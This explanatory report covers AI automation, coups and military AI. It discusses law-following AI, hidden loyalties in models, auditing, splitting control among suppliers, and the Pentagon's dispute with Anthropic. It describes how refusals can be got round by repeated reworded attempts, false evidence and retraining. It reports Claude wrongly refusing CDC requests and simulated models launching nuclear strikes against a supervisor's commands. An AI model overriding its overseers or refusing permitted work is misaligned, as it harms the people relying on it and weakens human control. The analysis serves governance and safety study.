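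Governments could come to need their people less without anyone planning a coup. Companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't, and a state that refuses to automate falls behind its rivals. As AI companies grow, they also gain influence over the laws that might have slowed them down. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American national income has stayed at about 60 per cent for over a century, so a large fall would be new to modern governments. People might still vote while politicians relied on AI to draft laws and predict unrest, and taxes on AI profits funded the government.

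*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts that states would have less reason to serve citizens whose labour they did not need, but disputes the conclusion that humanity as a whole would lose power. It argues that the income from the machines would go to their owners, and that the people who run the leading states and AI companies have strong reasons to keep control for themselves. It estimates that if engineers can make AI do what its users want, a future in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as one in which a few people gain nearly all of it or one in which uncontrolled AI causes a catastrophe.

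This disagreement matters little to ordinary citizens facing a ruler, since both sides expect them to lose their bargaining power. The critic's second objection matters more to them: because the process is gradual, people could see it happening and respond, for example by taxing AI heavily and sharing out the money. They would have to do so while governments still obeyed election results, because by the time the loss was obvious, a strike might no longer hurt anyone.

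Kulveit and colleagues may also underrate the power of votes alone. Most pensioners in rich democracies neither work nor fight, and many pay less tax than they receive in benefits, yet governments treat them generously because they vote in large numbers. The example is imperfect, since working people support pensioners too, partly because they expect to grow old themselves. But it suggests that citizens the state does not need can still do well as long as politicians who lose elections leave office.

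The abstract of Von Knebel's review ranks the automation of labour, together with rising inequality, as the greatest threat to democracy, and gives automated armies and cheaper repression a contributing role. The reasoning is that rulers extended the vote when they needed educated workers and when growing equality made the demands of the poor less frightening. Automation might reduce the need for those workers and increase inequality.

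The ranking is a judgement drawn from other people's research, and the review's conclusion describes both threats without saying which is worse. Von Knebel also concentrates on transitions to democracy that rulers began or helped along, and largely sets revolutions aside, so soldiers look less important than they would in a study of Petrograd or Dhaka. The two kinds of automation would probably also take effect at different speeds, since losing jobs and tax revenue might weaken the public's position over decades, while an automated army could end a democracy in a day by obeying an unlawful order.

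They could also reinforce each other. Von Knebel suggests that the rulers of an automated economy might go on providing basic services to keep their people content, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such dictatorships could be the most stable of all. But the Saudi government made its 2011 promises while crowds were overthrowing neighbouring governments. A government that had machines to guard it and did not need its people's work would have less reason to pay to keep them content.

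## Whether military machines can be made to refuse unlawful orders

People who argue that machines could replace soldiers assume that the machines would obey whoever controls them. Whether they would depends on how engineers build them, since engineers can already train AI models to refuse some requests. The law has long required soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, though they have not always done so.

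### The soldier's duty to refuse

Soldiers must obey lawful orders, but many countries also require them to refuse manifestly unlawful ones, which any ordinary person would recognise as illegal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime can plead that he was following orders only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it plainly directs a crime. A soldier who refuses a doubtful order therefore risks a court martial if he has misjudged it.

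In October 1956 an Israeli border police battalion received orders to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew in a group of Arab villages, although many villagers were at work and had not heard of it. Officers in several villages let latecomers go home, but the platoon at Kafr Qasim killed nearly 50 people. A military court convicted eight of the men and wrote that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order. All eight were free by 1960.

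Even when a commander lets his men refuse an order, perhaps few will. In July 1942, before a German reserve police battalion shot some 1,500 Jews from the Polish town of Józefów, its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel able to take part. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once, though more dropped out after the shooting began.

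Nobody knows how often the duty to refuse unlawful orders has worked, because a massacre leaves far more evidence than an order that soldiers quietly refused. The duty probably helps most when soldiers already have other reasons to refuse, such as sympathy for the people they are told to attack, because it gives them a respectable excuse. At Kafr Qasim, it mattered that several officers received the same order and decided separately, whereas identical machines would in effect have made a single decision.

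### What a machine would need

A machine that refused unlawful orders, as soldiers have a duty to do, would need a rule about which orders to refuse, accurate information about what it was being asked to do, and protection against people who wanted to change the rule.

A contract that forbids unlawful uses restrains an official who respects contracts, but a military machine will refuse unlawful orders only if its engineers have trained it to. The limits Anthropic set on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, for example, were purely contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the models.

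Even a well-trained machine can be deceived. A ruler who controls its cameras and messages could feed it false evidence that a peaceful crowd is armed, or that parliament has declared an emergency. Soldiers can be lied to as well, but they can phone relatives, hear the news for themselves, and see who is in front of them. An officer at Kafr Qasim could see that the people he faced were coming home from work.

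A ruler could also repeat an unlawful order until a machine obeys. Suppose the machine refuses 99 per cent of the time, and its operators can reword the order and wipe its memory after each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A company could log refusals and investigate repeated attempts, but Davidson and colleagues point out that this helps little where a single bad response could be catastrophic. They advise armies not to deploy AI until it is much more robust than it was in 2025.

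Retraining is probably the hardest problem. According to the court's order, Claude models cannot be updated like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. Those tests could reveal that someone had removed a safeguard, but a ruler could also use them to check that the new model would obey him.

### AI that follows the law

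O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in government should serve their superiors only within the law. An agent would refuse illegal orders, and would also refuse to carry out legal orders by illegal means. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen", and argue that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

Older proposals of this kind usually required programmers to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI can read statutes and court decisions directly. They want the law to place duties on AI agents themselves. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, considers this their central innovation, because the agents would have these duties without the full rights of legal persons.

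The case for building government AI to obey the law is that punishment works poorly in government. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president may pardon those who do not. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that an AI agent does not fear prison or disgrace, so it lacks some of the reasons human officials have to obey the law.

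AI's legal skill is improving quickly. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025, according to the workshop report. But an exam question supplies the facts, and in a coup the two sides would disagree about them. Workshop participants also asked whether an agent should follow the wording of a law or its purpose, and how strictly. An agent that enforced every rule perfectly could make rarely used laws much harsher than legislators intended.

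### Dividing control of the machines

Davidson and colleagues also want AI to follow the law, but they propose other measures to limit the damage if some of it does not. They recommend that no one person control enough military machines to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. The army would buy its AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems would not affect the whole force.

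Whether using several suppliers makes a coup less likely depends on what the uncompromised machines do. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its machines.

| | One supplier | Four equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least part of the force is compromised | 5% | 19% |
| Chance that at least half of it is compromised | 5% | 1.4% |

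Buying from four suppliers would cut the risk from 5 per cent to 1.4 per cent if the other machines would fight back and plotters therefore needed half the force. If the others would stand idle, as most of Dahomey's army did in 1967, a quarter of the force might be enough, and the risk would rise to 19 per cent. The calculation assumes that the suppliers are independent, but they would not be if they all built on one company's model.

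Davidson and colleagues want outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties in each model, its training data and the code that produced it. Different teams would handle different stages of training, and several people would review the code. The developers would also keep a digital fingerprint of the finished model to reveal any later change.

A foreign government or a suspicious parliament would still struggle to confirm that the machines would refuse unlawful orders. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no comparable test for AI models that experts on all sides would accept.

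Davidson and colleagues also propose sharing access to powerful AI with legislators of all major parties, auditors and other parts of government, so that a president's office could not use it to outwit everyone else. They suggest that an AI asked to help with a coup should refuse and also alert independent people. This could matter a great deal, because if only the ruler learns of the refusal, he can have the machine retrained. Bangladesh's junior officers had more effect because they refused in front of one another.

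### A disputed election

A dispute over who is entitled to give orders is a hard case for any of these designs. Suppose a president's term ends at noon on Friday. The electoral commission has declared the challenger the winner by 51 per cent to 49, but the president alleges fraud and will not leave. He orders the army's machines to clear the challenger's supporters from the parliament building. The challenger takes the oath of office there and orders the same machines to remove the president from his palace.

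Neither order is manifestly unlawful, because each would be lawful if the person giving it were president, so the machines need some other way to decide whether to obey.

| Rule in the machines | If the commission's count is honest | If the commission rigged the count |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the president in office | The loser stays in power | The real winner stays in power |
| Obey whoever the commission names | The real winner takes power | The loser takes power |
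| Obey the highest court | Depends on the court | Depends on the court |
| Use force for neither | Depends on human troops | Depends on human troops |

Machines built to obey the highest court, whose job is to settle disputes about the law, could still end up fighting to keep a defeated president in power. In Ivory Coast's election of 2010, the electoral commission declared that Alassane Ouattara had beaten President Laurent Gbagbo with about 54 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Council, which an ally of Gbagbo led and which had the final word in law, cancelled results from parts of the north and declared Gbagbo the winner. Machines that obeyed the Council would have fought for him. Both men took the oath of office on the same day, and about 3,000 people died before Ouattara's forces, with French and United Nations help, captured Gbagbo in April 2011.

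The machines could instead wait until two of three institutions agreed, such as the court, the parliament and the commission. If the president had a 20 per cent chance of controlling each one, independently of the others, his chance of controlling at least two would be about 10 per cent. But a president who has packed the court has often weakened the other two. Agreement might also take weeks, while the machines would have to respond within hours.

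Until then, I think the least bad rule would be for the machines to keep guarding borders and power stations and use no force for either claimant. But this rule favours whoever has human troops. If the president has 500 loyal guards and the challenger has none, the president keeps the palace and may take the parliament too. The machines could defend parliament and the court against any attacker, but they would then have to work out who was attacking.

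### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It doubted Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons and argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

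At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, though he said that the Pentagon, not private companies, made military decisions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

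Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could do neither once the Pentagon had deployed a model. The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic rejected its contract terms, not because of the company's views on safety, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

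On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law did not require the government to show hostile intent, and that the judges thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges also held that Claude's training could constrain the military even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

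*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

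A model that refused only unlawful orders would be compatible with the Pentagon's formula, since it would still be available for every lawful use. The difficulty is who decides what is lawful. If the appeals court's reasoning stands, officials might be able to exclude a supplier because they fear its model would refuse a lawful order by mistake.

### When refusal is dangerous

The fear that machines would wrongly refuse lawful orders is reasonable. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A wrong refusal in battle could kill soldiers relying on the machine. If Ukraine's ground robots wrongly refused one mission in 1,000, 25 missions a month would fail at their recent rate. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company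 creates uncertainty in military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of technology that the armed forces depend on.

Some people worry more about a machine that acts against its commanders than about one that refuses to act. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which AI models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. A machine that can only refuse is much safer in this respect, because it cannot start a war by itself. Limiting refusals to orders to use force at home would also be safer, because an hour's delay while people check an order will usually do less harm there than in battle. A ruler might get around this limit by calling protesters foreign fighters, so the machine would still need reliable information.

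### What a determined ruler could do

A ruler whose machines refuse orders may be able to buy others that obey. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which would have a veto over it. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards, but argue that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that a leader acting alone could not change certain safeguards, such as a contract with a company.

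The dispute with Anthropic partly supports both views. The contract did not stop the government from turning to other suppliers, but the Pentagon allowed itself six months to replace Claude. A safeguard that takes months to remove could prevent a coup that someone plans in a week after losing an election. It would do much less against a leader who spends years preparing, especially one with a compliant legislature.

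Law-following machines would also carry out repression that the law allows. East German law permitted border guards to shoot people trying to escape to the West. After reunification, German courts convicted some of the guards anyway, holding that no law could justify killing unarmed people for trying to leave. A machine trained to follow East German statutes would have fired. Even in a democracy, a leader could use cheap AI to enforce minor laws against opponents and ignore the same offences by supporters.

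Davidson and colleagues would therefore add a rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests, but someone has to decide what counts as partisan. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to moral principles partly because elected legislatures write laws and courts can settle disputes about them. Each rule that a machine's designers add to the law to stop a bad government from abusing it also takes some power from a good government.

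### American and international rules

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The directive requires the people who use these weapons to follow the law of war, but it neither requires the weapons to refuse unlawful orders nor limits how many of them one person may command. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

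Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can block a treaty that most countries want. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations in New York. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a ban on "killer robots" in the summer of 2026, but in July Kritski and Almeida (2026) wrote in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that there was still no global control on them.

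A treaty from the Geneva talks might not protect protesters from their own government's autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers wars between states and, for countries that have accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. The amendment expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a ruler who sent autonomous weapons against protesters could argue that the treaty did not apply.
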